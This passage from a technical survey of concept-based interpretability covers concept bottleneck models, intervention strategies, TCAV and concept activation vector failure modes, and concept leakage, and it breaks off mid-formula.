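On LIBERTy, matched texts gave better estimates than edited texts, reversing the earlier ranking. Toker and colleagues averaged the three kinds of distance from CEBaB into one error. They also measured how often a method correctly orders the effects of two changes, which random guessing would get right about half the time. Counterfactuals written by Gemini 1.5 Pro had an error of 0.55 and ordered the effects correctly 49% of the time. The best matching method had an error of 0.34 and ordered them correctly 74% of the time. It uses a network trained on the same prediction task to decide which texts are similar.

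Toker and colleagues think that language models did well on CEBaB because they edit texts much as people do, and people wrote CEBaB's correct answers. But LIBERTy has the opposite bias, because Gemini had to predict the consequences of each change without the equations, while matching used texts that those equations had produced. Newer models might also edit better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, which dates from 2024.

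Telling Gemini about the mediators did not help. On the job applications, the prompt that let the mediators change had an average error of 0.57, compared with 0.54 for one that kept every other concept fixed. Toker and colleagues still describe the first prompt as the best and use it in the main comparison. The difference between the two prompts is too small to explain why matching did better.

The best matching method also had an advantage with some of the models. Its similarity measure comes from a DeBERTa network, and its error was only 0.16 when the model being explained was another DeBERTa trained for the same task. When the model was GPT-4o, which had no such training, the method's error was 0.48, compared with 0.58 for Gemini's edits.

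## 2020: concept bottleneck models and correction by hand

The causal methods above change a concept by editing the input, and an edit to a text or photograph can change more than the editor intended. If a network contains one number for each concept, a person can change any of those numbers directly and recompute the output. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues designed networks that allow this in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). In one of their examples, a radiologist uses a network to grade arthritis from a knee X-ray. If she realizes that the "bone spur" it detected is only a flaw in the image, she can correct that value and get a new grade.

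### A network with a named layer in the middle

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) has two parts. The concept encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into $k$ numbers, one for each named concept, and the label predictor $f$ computes the label from those numbers alone:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$$

The attribute classifiers of 2009 had the same two stages. Koh and colleagues added a simple way to turn a modern deep network into a CBM, by giving one layer exactly $k$ units and training each to match one concept. Training requires concept annotations as well as labels, but the finished model needs only the image.

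There are two losses. The concept loss $L_C$ measures the error in the predicted concepts, and the label loss $L_Y$ measures the error in the predicted label. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of using them, where $c$ and $y$ are the true concepts and label and the sums run over the training examples:

- Independent training fits the parts separately. The encoder minimizes $\sum L_C(g(x), c)$, and the label predictor minimizes $\sum L_Y(f(c), y)$, so the label predictor only ever sees true concept values.
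- Sequential training fits the encoder in the same way, freezes it, and then minimizes $\sum L_Y(f(g(x)), y)$. The label predictor can now adapt to the encoder's mistakes, for example by giving less weight to a concept that the encoder often gets wrong.
- Joint training fits both parts at once by minimizing $\sum [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + \lambda L_C(g(x), c)]$. The encoder can now adjust its concept values to suit the label. With $\lambda$ close to zero, the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large $\lambda$ it resembles sequential training.

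All three assume that once the concepts are known, the input adds no information about the label, which Knab and colleagues write as $y \perp x \mid c$. If two species share every concept on the list, a CBM that obeys this assumption can only guess between them, as in the 2009 example of cats and dogs. Joint training in particular can get around this limit by encoding extra information in the concept values, a problem called leakage.

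The concepts don't have to cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for swelling can make the predicted grade more accurate, although reducing the patient's swelling would not cure the arthritis. An intervention therefore shows only how the network's prediction depends on a concept.

### Knees and birds

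The knee data contain 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from 4,172 patients. The label is a severity grade from 0 to 3. The ten concepts describe bone spurs, hardened bone and narrowing of the joint space in different parts of the knee. Radiologists had assessed them separately for each X-ray, and doctors use such signs to decide the grade, so this task suits the assumption unusually well. Koh and colleagues dropped eight other concepts, such as cysts, each of which was absent in at least 95% of the training data.

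For birds, Koh and colleagues used 112 of the 312 attributes in CUB. Paid workers without expert knowledge had made the original annotations, and they might disagree over whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. The researchers therefore gave every photograph of a species the majority value of each attribute for that species. For example, if most crow photographs were labeled as showing black wings, all of them received that label.

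The table gives the errors on new images. For knees, the errors are root mean square errors (RMSE), a measure of typical error that gives large misses extra weight. The label error is in grades, and the concept error is in standard deviations. For the ordinary network, the concept error comes from linear models trained on its activations, similar to the classifiers TCAV uses.

| Model | Knee grade (RMSE) | Knee concepts (RMSE) | Bird species wrong (%) | Bird concepts wrong (%) |
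|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0 | 3.4 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3 | 3.4 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5 | 9.3 |

The bottleneck did not increase error on the knee task. On birds, joint training had an error 2.4 points higher than the ordinary network's, and the other two training methods were more than six points worse. Another network, which predicted the concepts as extra outputs beside the species, had an error of 16.2%, lower than the ordinary network's. The concept annotations were therefore useful, and the loss came from making the species prediction depend only on the predicted concepts. But in that network, changing a predicted concept has no effect on the predicted species.

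The low concept error rates for birds make the models seem more accurate than they are, because a typical concept is absent about nine times as often as it is present. The F1 score, which a model can't raise by always answering "absent", was 0.92 for the CBMs and 0.77 for the linear models. Koh and colleagues conclude that people who know which concepts matter should train a network on them instead of hoping to find them in a network trained without them.

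The sequential model also needed only about a quarter of the knee data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation for a much simpler case, in which both steps are linear regressions on $d$ inputs. With enough training data,

$$R \leq \frac{\sigma_C^2 + (k/d)\,\sigma_Y^2}{\sigma_C^2 + \sigma_Y^2}$$

Here $R$ is the excess error of the independent CBM divided by that of the ordinary model. Excess error is the part that more data could remove, and $\sigma_Y^2$ and $\sigma_C^2$ measure the noise in the label and the concepts. The independent CBM helps most when there are few concepts and they have little noise. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, $\sigma_Y^2 = 1$ and $\sigma_C^2 = 0.1$, the bound is 0.11/1.1, or 0.1. If the concepts are as noisy as the label, it rises to about 0.5.

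The last accuracy test changed the backgrounds. Koh and colleagues cut the birds out of their photographs and gave each species its own kind of background for training, such as a forest path, then reassigned the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test photographs, and the CBMs between 48.2% and 49.6%. A concept such as "black wings" belongs to several species and so appears against several backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it. The CBMs still misclassified almost half the photographs, and their concept error was about 7%, twice the usual rate. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a network more robust.

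### One correction, step by step

Suppose a CBM has three concepts and a linear label predictor, and has to choose between a yellow warbler and a warbling vireo. The photograph shows a yellow warbler, which has a yellow body and crown and no pale stripe above the eye. The encoder misses most of this:

| | Mostly yellow | Yellow crown | Eye stripe | Score before | Score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
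| Predicted value | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | | |
| Weight for yellow warbler | 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Weight for warbling vireo | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

The warbler's initial score is 2 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.6, and the vireo's is −0.2 − 0.3 + 3 × 0.4 = 0.7, so the model predicts "vireo". A user who can't name the species can still see that the bird is mostly yellow and change that concept's value from 0.2 to 1. The scores then become 2.2 and −0.1, and the softmax probability of "yellow warbler" rises from 48% to 91%.

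In the knee experiment, correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 grades to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues had fixed the order of corrections in advance, starting with the concept whose correction helped most on a separate set of X-rays. For birds, they corrected whole groups of concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and chose the groups at random. Accuracy improved substantially, but only after they had corrected several groups.

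The experiments took corrections from the datasets' annotations instead of having radiologists or birdwatchers make them, so the simulated expert never disagreed with the annotations. Most of the knee annotations came from a single radiologist. Koh and colleagues suggest that a radiologist working with a CBM might do better than either alone, but they say that showing this would take careful studies with people.

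### Why an accurate model can respond badly

Independent training was slightly worse than the other two methods on the knee X-rays before correction, but best after all ten concepts had been corrected. Its label predictor had learned from true concept values, which are what a correction supplies, while the other two had learned from the encoder's outputs. If a jointly trained encoder gives the concept "yellow" a value of 0.9 for one yellow species and 0.6 for another, the label predictor can learn to use that difference, and correcting both values to 1 removes it.

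The effect can be strong enough to make corrections harmful. Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee X-rays with $\lambda = 0.01$, which gave the concepts much less weight than the label in the training loss. Replacing this model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

A second difficulty with birds was that the sequential and joint label predictors took logits as input, and no logit corresponds exactly to "present". Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of each concept's logits in the training data for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They also trained a joint model that passed on probabilities, which a user can set to 1 or 0. It responded better to corrections, but its error without them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the joint model that used logits.

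On the knee X-rays, a linear label predictor and a small three-layer network were about equally accurate before corrections, but the linear predictor benefited less from them, for reasons that remained unexplained. Someone who wants a model that people can correct therefore has to test how much corrections improve it.

### Which concept to ask about first

Work on CBMs grew slowly at first. Knab and colleagues found 11 papers from 2023 and 33 from 2024, and more than 80% of the papers in their survey use only images. Researchers asked early on how to use an expert's time, since checking 112 concepts for every bird is tedious.

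*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compared several rules for choosing which concepts to correct. The simplest rule picks the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. On CUB, halving the species error took 12 corrections with this rule and 43 in random order. When each correction covered a whole group of concepts, the advantage was smaller, with 7 of the 28 groups needed instead of 11.

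Another rule also considers how much the answer would matter. It scores concept $i$ by the expected change in the prediction:

$$s_i = (1 - \hat{c}_i)\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i = 0} \,\|\, \hat{y}) + \hat{c}_i\, D(\hat{y}_{c_i = 1} \,\|\, \hat{y})$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The rule uses both possible answers and weights each by its predicted probability. For the warbler, the scores are 0.12 for "mostly yellow", 0.17 for "yellow crown" and 0.30 for "eye stripe", so both rules would select the eye stripe first. The answer "no" would correct the label, but the largest mistake was in the body colour, which the model predicted more confidently. Shin and colleagues also tried correcting the largest mistake first. This worked extremely well, but in real use nobody knows in advance where that mistake is.

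The expected-change rule was the best practical one on SkinCon, a set of skin photographs that doctors annotated with concepts, although its lead over random order was smaller than on CUB. Shin and colleagues also found that sharing a fixed total of questions across a batch of images worked better than asking the same number about each, because difficult images could get more.

Questions can also differ in cost. On a chest X-ray, almost anyone can see a fracture or a medical device, while other signs require a radiologist. Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, score each concept as

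$$\text{score}_i = \alpha U_i + \beta I_i - \gamma q_i$$

where $U_i$ is the uncertainty about the concept, $I_i$ is its expected influence on the currently predicted label, and $q_i$ is the cost of asking. They choose the three weights using a small separate dataset, and the model asks one question at a time until its budget runs out. They report accuracy gains of 5 to 10% over competing methods after only five questions, on birds, knees and chest X-rays. The idea of asking people about a bird's attributes was older. Chauhan and colleagues credit Branson and colleagues (2010) with the same setting, but their method assumed that once the species is known, the photograph says nothing more about the attributes.

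### When the correction is wrong

On CUB, correcting every concept reduced the species error to zero. On SkinCon, it left an error of about 29%. The difference arises partly because Koh and colleagues, and most researchers after them, gave every photograph of a bird species the same concept values, so a full set of corrections amounts to looking the species up in a table. Shin and colleagues confirmed with artificial data that corrections help less when examples of one class differ in their concepts. Corrections also help less when the concept set is incomplete. With half of the necessary concepts hidden, correcting all the remaining concepts still left 13% of the labels wrong.

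Because of the majority values, correcting a concept to its true value can also make the prediction worse. Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, but a few have white ones. Shin and colleagues found that the model could identify these few correctly when it mistook their underparts for black, but correcting the value to white could lead it to the wrong species. They warn that if a model predicted people's jobs and used "race" as a concept, majority values would disadvantage minorities within each job.

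Correction can also cause errors when part of the bird is out of sight. Researchers, including Koh and colleagues, commonly "correct" the concepts for that part to zero. When Shin and colleagues did this on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, the species error rose to more than seven times its original level. The user enters zero to mean "not visible", but a label predictor trained to associate the species with black wings processes it as "not black". Knab and colleagues point out that most CBMs cannot distinguish between weak evidence, a definite "no" and an unknown value.

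Experts can also be unsure or mistaken. According to *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues, 2024), Collins and colleagues (2023) explored the advantages of recording people's uncertainty instead of assuming they are always right. In the warbler example, a user who wrongly reports an eye stripe and sets it to 1 raises the probability of "vireo" from 52% to 92%. If the user is only 70% sure and can enter 0.7, the probability rises only to 79%. But entering 0.7 for "mostly yellow", which is correct, gives the warbler a probability of 80% instead of 91%.

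Few studies have used real experts, so it is hard to judge how much these problems matter in practice. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, call the effectiveness of human interventions an open question.

### Passing a correction on

When the user reports that the warbler is mostly yellow, the original CBM leaves "yellow crown" at 0.3, although mostly yellow birds often have yellow crowns. Vandenhirtz and colleagues proposed stochastic CBMs to use such connections. Their encoder predicts a multivariate normal distribution over the concept logits. This consists of a mean $\mu$ for each concept and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the logits vary together. If a user corrects concept $s$ and its logit moves from $\mu_s$ to $\eta'_s$, the mean of every other concept $r$ becomes

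$$\bar{\mu}_r = \mu_r + \frac{\Sigma_{rs}}{\Sigma_{ss}}(\eta'_s - \mu_s)$$

The size of the step $\eta'_s - \mu_s$ matters. The 95th percentile that Koh and colleagues used could lie below the current prediction, which would push the other concepts the wrong way. A very large step would overwrite the information the encoder extracted from the image. Vandenhirtz and colleagues therefore move the logit in the right direction, but only to the edge of a confidence region around the prediction.

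For one concept with variance 1 and a 95% region, the step is 1.96. The crown's probability of 0.3 corresponds to a logit of −0.85. If the covariance with "mostly yellow" is 0.8, the new logit is −0.85 + 0.8 × 1.96 = 0.72, a probability of about 0.67. With the weights from the earlier table, a single answer from the user increases the warbler's average lead over the vireo from 2.3 to about 3.4.

The covariance matrix can be different for each image or the same for all of them. A shared matrix makes it easier for a person to see which concepts the model treats as related, but it can't represent relationships that vary between images. To limit leakage, the label predictor receives randomly drawn yes-or-no values instead of logits, and the model averages its predictions over many draws. Vandenhirtz and colleagues report significantly more effective corrections on artificial data and on images,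 including images that a vision-language model had annotated with concepts. A later method, *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), adds the connections between concepts to an existing CBM without retraining it from scratch.

Passing a correction on to related concepts saves time when the usual pattern holds, but it also spreads mistakes. A user who wrongly reports a yellow body changes the crown as well, and even a correct report can produce the wrong crown color if the bird has a black cap.

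*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) lets the designer decide which concepts may influence each other. In its model of clothing photographs, a correction to "clothes" changes "tops", which then affects classes such as "T-shirt" and "pullover". The designer can also mark concepts as mutually exclusive, so that raising the value of one tail colour lowers the others. This prevents the model from using connections that make no sense to the designer, but someone has to know which connections are right.

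### Correcting a network that has no bottleneck

Most networks in use were never trained on named concepts. According to Knab and colleagues, Laguna and colleagues (2024) tried to make such opaque networks open to correction by introducing an implicit concept layer. Fine-tuning an existing network this way may require far fewer concept annotations. Vandenhirtz and colleagues mention work that needs these annotations only for a small validation set instead of the whole training set.

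Koh and colleagues had objected to this idea in 2020. Even if some combination of activations predicts "bone spur" well, it is unclear how to change the activations so that only the network's representation of the bone spur changes. A change might also alter how the network represents the narrowing of the joint, which often occurs with bone spurs, or leave other traces of the bone spur for later layers to use. In a CBM, the concept values are the label predictor's only input, so the user at least knows that the correction reached that input, whatever other information the values may carry.

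## From 2020: how concept activation vectors fail

Koh and colleagues' doubt about changing a single concept in a trained network's activations also applies to TCAV, which relies on small steps along a concept activation vector (CAV). If the vector doesn't match the concept, the TCAV score measures the effect of something else. In 2020, Soni and colleagues tried to make CAVs more stable by training them on slightly altered concept examples. Later work found several separate causes of error.

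### Different random pictures, different scores

Each new draw of random comparison examples gives a different CAV, so one run might produce a TCAV score of 0.7 and the next a score of 0.5, which would mean no effect. Wenkmann and Garreau proved in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* that, under mild conditions, the sum of the variances of a CAV's entries shrinks in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text and vision-language models matched this result.

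In most of these experiments, however, the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly constant as $N$ grew, because the score is the fraction of images with positive sensitivity, however small. Suppose that among 100 zebra photographs, the sensitivity to "dotted" is clearly positive for 40, clearly negative for 20 and truly zero for the other 40. Adding random examples might shrink the measured values for those last 40 from around ±0.1 to around ±0.001, but their signs would still be random. Since all 100 photographs share one CAV, the 40 signs can flip together, making the score jump between 0.4 and 0.8.

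Wenkmann and Garreau therefore support Kim and colleagues' practice of averaging the scores from several runs, with the random examples divided among the runs. With $s$ independent runs, the variance falls in proportion to $1/s$.

Schnoor and colleagues object that each run then has fewer examples, which makes its CAV noisier. If a photograph's true sensitivity is twice the standard deviation of the noise in a CAV trained on all the examples, that CAV gives the correct positive sign 98% of the time. When five CAVs each use a fifth of the examples, the noise is $\sqrt{5}$ times larger and each gives the correct sign only 81% of the time. The averaged score is more stable, but it is closer to 0.5 and so understates the evidence.

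Their alternative, α-TCAV, trains one CAV on all the examples and replaces the count of signs with a smooth function:

$$\text{TCAV}^{(\kappa)} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Phi\left(\kappa\, \frac{S(x_i)}{\tau_i}\right)$$

Here $S(x_i)$ is the sensitivity for input $x_i$, $m$ is the number of inputs, and $\tau_i$ is the standard deviation of that sensitivity across draws of examples. $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. With $\kappa = 1$, a sensitivity of 0.1 standard deviations counts as 0.54 and one of −0.1 as 0.46, while in the original score they count as 1 and 0. A sensitivity of three standard deviations still counts as 0.999.

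The user chooses $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 1$, each term is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming normally distributed noise and no prior expectation either way. At $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the expected score matches the average of $s$ runs, and under the same noise model its variance is no larger. With a very large $\kappa$, the score becomes the original TCAV score. In tests on ten attributes and ten species from CUB, the smooth scores varied less than the original ones and ranked the concepts in almost the same order.

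Smoothing only reduces noise from the random choice of examples. An attribute such as a yellow belly is more common in some species than in others, so its CAV may partly reflect those species. When Schnoor and colleagues gave each species equal weight in the reference direction they used for checking, the results could differ considerably from those obtained by pooling the photographs. More data would make the pooled CAV more precise but would not remove any influence of species.

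### The collection the examples come from

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how much the source of the labelled pictures matters. They explained one network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, using ADE20k and Pascal, two of the collections in Broden. For each of 32 concepts, they trained one CAV on each collection. The CAVs recognised their concepts well, with an average ROC AUC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

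But the two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a large layer usually score close to 0. For "rock", the similarity was slightly negative. Network Dissection also gave 60 of 123 units very different labels depending on the collection. It labeled one of them "pool table" using ADE20k and "horse" using Pascal.

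Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences in the collections' contents are the cause. For example, dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal's pictures and 0.5% of ADE20k's. The researchers advise using pictures similar to the network's training data, but acknowledge that few large collections have concept labels.

They also question whether some concepts can explain a class at all. If a network recognises bedrooms by their beds, beds should be easier for it to learn than bedrooms. To check this, they trained linear classifiers for the Broden concepts on a network's activations and measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the concept above the rest. After adjusting for how common each concept or class is, the median was 7.6% for the concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. One explanation method explained the class "bathroom", which scored 43.3%, using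 five concepts that were all harder to learn, with scores from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easy to learn. But part of the gap may come from a shortage of labeled examples. A typical Broden concept has about 50, according to Wenkmann and Garreau, so a new classifier might fail to learn a concept that the scene network detects well.

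### Layers, mixtures and positions

In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied CAVs with a synthetic dataset called Elements. Each image contains several simple objects that vary in colour, brightness, size, shape, texture and position. Researchers choose which combinations occur and what defines a class, such as "contains a striped triangle", so they know which concepts an accurate network must use.

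Nicolson and colleagues first studied disagreement between layers. Suppose the next layer computes $\max(0, a - 1)$ from an activation $a$. Adding 1 to $a$ changes the result by 0 if $a$ was 0, but by 1 if $a$ was 2, so no single step in the later layer matches the earlier step for both inputs. They prove that an exact match for all inputs requires the computation between the layers to have a very special form, the sum of a linear function and a periodic function whose period is exactly the CAV.

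TCAV scores from different layers can therefore contradict each other. In a network trained on Elements, the CAVs for "cross" were more than 93% accurate in every layer, but the concept seemed to raise the score for "solid red squares" in one layer and lower it in the next. In a network trained on ImageNet, Nicolson and colleagues checked whether each layer's TCAV score was above that of random directions. The layers split evenly for only 2.1% of concept-class pairs, but for 14%, at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest. Later layers represent more complex features, so CAVs from different layers may capture different aspects of a concept, and conflicting scores could each be correct for their own layer. Nicolson and colleagues recommend testing several layers. *E-TCAV* (2026) reports better agreement among the layers of a network's final block when the CAVs are computed with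 a method called SignalCAV.

A CAV can also mix concepts, which Nicolson and colleagues call entanglement. They trained one network on images in which colours and shapes were independent and another on images in which every red object was a triangle. For the class "striped triangles", the first network had high TCAV scores only for "striped" and "triangle". The second also had a high score for "red", because its CAVs for "red" and "triangle" pointed in more similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues consider the score for "red" misleading, since the network classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles correctly. But if red objects in the test images were also always triangles, the network could have used red as an extra clue without making mistakes, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it ignored red.

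Even in the dataset without the link between red and triangles, the CAV for "red" pointed partly away from those for "blue" and "green", because an object can have only one colour. It therefore also represented "not blue" and "not green". *ICON decomposition* (2026) notes that CAVs share this weakness with ordinary classifiers trained on activations, whose results also include the contributions of correlated concepts. Nicolson and colleagues suggest comparing the CAVs of related concepts before interpreting any of their scores.

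The third problem is that a CAV can depend on where the concept appears in the image. In a convolutional network, the entries of a CAV can be arranged in the same grid as the activations, and the length of the vector in each cell shows how much that region contributes. When all the concept examples had stripes on the left, the lengths on the right were close to zero, so the CAV represented "stripes on the left". Such a CAV can be useful when position matters to the network. In a network trained to recognise striped triangles on the left, "stripes on the left" had a high TCAV score, while the score for "stripes on the right" often didn't differ significantly from that of random directions. A user who wants a CAV for stripes anywhere in the image can plot the lengths and, if they are uneven, add flipped copies of the examples.

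### Separating a concept and pointing towards it

A CAV is the weight vector of a classifier, and the weights that best separate two groups don't necessarily point from one group to the other. Suppose a layer has two activations. Stripes add 1 to the first and don't change the second, while brightness adds the same amount $e$ to both. A striped picture then has activations $(1 + e,\ e)$, and a plain one has $(e,\ e)$.

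If brightness varies a lot, the first activation alone predicts stripes poorly. The first activation minus the second is always 1 for striped pictures and 0 for plain ones, so it separates them perfectly. The classifier therefore learns weights proportional to (1, −1), which gives a CAV of (0.71, −0.71). This is 45 degrees away from (1, 0), the change that stripes cause in the activations. If the rest of the network computes a class's logit as $a_1 + 2a_2$, adding stripes raises the logit by 1. But the sensitivity along the CAV is 0.71 − 2 × 0.71 = −0.71, so TCAV would indicate that stripes count against the class.

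Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, used similar two-dimensional examples and proposed reversing the regression. The classifier predicts the concept label $t$ from the activations $a$. Their pattern-based CAV instead comes from predicting each activation separately from the label:

$$h^{\text{pat}} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, t)}{\sigma_t^2}$$

Here $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the labels. When a concept is either present or absent, this vector points from the average activations without the concept to the average activations with it. In the example, brightness cancels out if its average is the same in both groups, which leaves (1, 0).

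To test this on real networks with a known true direction, Pahde and colleagues added a printed timestamp to photographs of skin and extra brightness to X-rays of hands, then recorded how the activations changed. At all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true change than the classifiers' CAVs were, although the classifiers were better at separating images with the addition from those without it.

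They also drew artificial birds of ten species, each defined by a single part, such as the wings, with the other parts chosen at random. An accurate network has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be as far from 0.5 as possible. Pattern-based CAVs achieved this for all three networks tested, while the usual CAVs did for only one. But the measure ignores whether the score is above or below 0.5, so a score of 0 would also have counted as a success.

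The difference of averages has become a common choice. Wenkmann and Garreau found it the most stable method for a given amount of computation, and *A High-Resolution Landscape Dataset for Concept-Based XAI* (2026) uses it to explain networks that predict where species live. But it is reliable only if nothing else differs on average between the groups. If the striped pictures in the example were brighter by 0.5 on average, the difference of averages would be (1.5, 0.5), but the classifier would still ignore brightness. Pahde and colleagues leave correlated concepts to future work and still prefer a classifier for deciding whether a picture contains a concept.

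### Tampering with the examples

All these errors can be accidental or deliberate. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown and Kvinge, 2021) showed that carefully chosen changes to the concept examples can radically alter a TCAV result without changing the network. The altered examples could make polka dots seem important for recognising zebras, or make stripes seem unimportant. An auditor therefore can't rely on TCAV scores based on concept pictures supplied by the company under audit.

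### What a TCAV result can support

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. When they compared medical concepts such as "irregular streaks" with random pictures, the classifiers behind the CAVs were only 50 to 65% accurate. Using pictures labelled as lacking the concept instead raised accuracy to 60 to 75%. But the CAVs for opposites, such as regular and irregular vascular structures, were then often more similar to each other than to the CAVs for other concepts, probably because they shared comparison pictures.

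Nicolson and colleagues declined to interpret the TCAV scores because the CAVs didn't seem to represent the concepts they were named for. The scores otherwise looked convincing. Many agreed across layers, and irregular features had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. The CAVs for "ruler", an object that appears in some of the photographs, were more accurate. But their scores indicated a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in another, so the researchers drew no conclusion about rulers either.

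A score deserves more trust if the CAV can identify the concept in new pictures, the result stays similar with new random examples and in neighbouring layers, and the CAVs of related concepts are similar in the expected ways. A high score then means that a small step along the CAV's direction raises the class score for most tested inputs, but the direction may still include a correlated concept. Someone who finds a high score for "ruler" should therefore edit the rulers out of some photographs and measure how much the predictions change. A score near 0.5 is not good evidence that the network doesn't use the concept, because the network might use it in another layer or in a form that no single direction captures.

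## From 2021: concept leakage

A CAV can reflect more than the concept it is named for, and so can a concept value in a CBM. Suppose a CBM reads microscope images of tumours and decides whether to recommend intensive treatment. Its only concept is "high-grade", which means that the tumour looks aggressive. Patients need intensive treatment only if the tumour is high-grade and has also spread to other organs. Spread isn't on the list of concepts, but the images contain faint hints of it, and the network might learn these values:

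| Patients | Predicted "high-grade" | Score (20 × value − 16) | Probability of "intensive treatment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-grade, has spread | 0.9 | 2 | 88% |
| High-grade, has not spread | 0.7 | −2 | 12% |
| Low-grade | 0.2 | −12 | almost 0% |

Both 0.9 and 0.7 count as "present", so the concept predictions are perfectly accurate. But the label predictor uses the difference between them to tell whether the cancer has spread, and a doctor who reads only "high-grade: yes" can't see that difference. If she confirms the concept for a patient in the second row by changing 0.7 to 1, the probability jumps from 12% to 98%. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, without numbers, to explain why leakage could be dangerous in medicine.

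### The first experiments

Koh and colleagues had found a joint model that became less accurate when they corrected its concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for the cause by training CBMs on the same knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. A label predictor that received the true value of that concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. The joint CBMs had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint CBM with all ten concepts, so their single concept output must have carried much more information than the concept itself. Independently trained CBMs had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about what the concept alone allows, and Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training might be the only kind that works as intended.

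Margeloiu and colleagues also drew heat maps to see which parts of a bird photograph affected each concept. For "wing pattern" the maps covered the whole bird, and for "leg colour" three heat-map methods all missed the leg, even though the models had predicted the concepts correctly. This also happened with independent training, so the label loss can't be the only reason. One likely reason is that every photograph of a species has the same concept values in this version of CUB, so an encoder can predict the wing pattern by recognising the species from any part of the bird. Margeloiu and colleagues caution that existing heat-map methods may be poorly suited to concept bottlenecks, and the maps are weaker evidence than the knee experiment.

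Leakage also occurs when the encoder is trained before the label predictor instead of jointly with it, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and trained the network to tell odd from even. The two concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", but the images included no fours or fives. Both concepts were therefore always absent, so a label predictor given their true values could reach only 50% accuracy. A CBM with sequential training reached 69%.

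The encoder was trained without the odd-or-even labels, but the probability it gave each digit of being a four varied slightly with the image's distance from its boundary between fours and everything else. These small differences preserved part of the layout of the data. The "four" values had a correlation of −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone is enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time. A label predictor trained on the encoder's outputs can pick up such differences even when the encoder was not trained to provide them.

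Another experiment left out a concept that the label depended on. The inputs came from three independent numbers, and the label was "yes" if at least two were positive. A label predictor given only the true signs of two numbers is right 75% of the time, because the signs determine the label when they agree and it has to guess when they differ. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a joint CBM on those two concepts, and its accuracy exceeded 90%. Each of its two concept values could also predict the missing third concept with an ROC AUC of about 0.75.

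Adding an unnamed unit to the network didn't prevent leakage. That unit didn't come to represent the missing concept, and the named units still carried information about it. Concept whitening didn't prevent leakage either, because two values can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. For example, if $a$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $a$ and $a^2$ have zero correlation, although $a$ determines $a^2$.

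### Measuring the surplus

Researchers measure leakage with information theory because leakage depends on how much information a predicted concept reveals. The entropy $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about $y$ without any evidence. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. The mutual information $I(a, y)$ is how much learning $a$ reduces the uncertainty about $y$ on average. It is zero only if $a$ and $y$ are independent, so unlike correlation, it detects every kind of dependence.

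Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the label from leakage between concepts. Their score for the label compares the predicted concept $\hat{c}_i$ with the true one $c_i$:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

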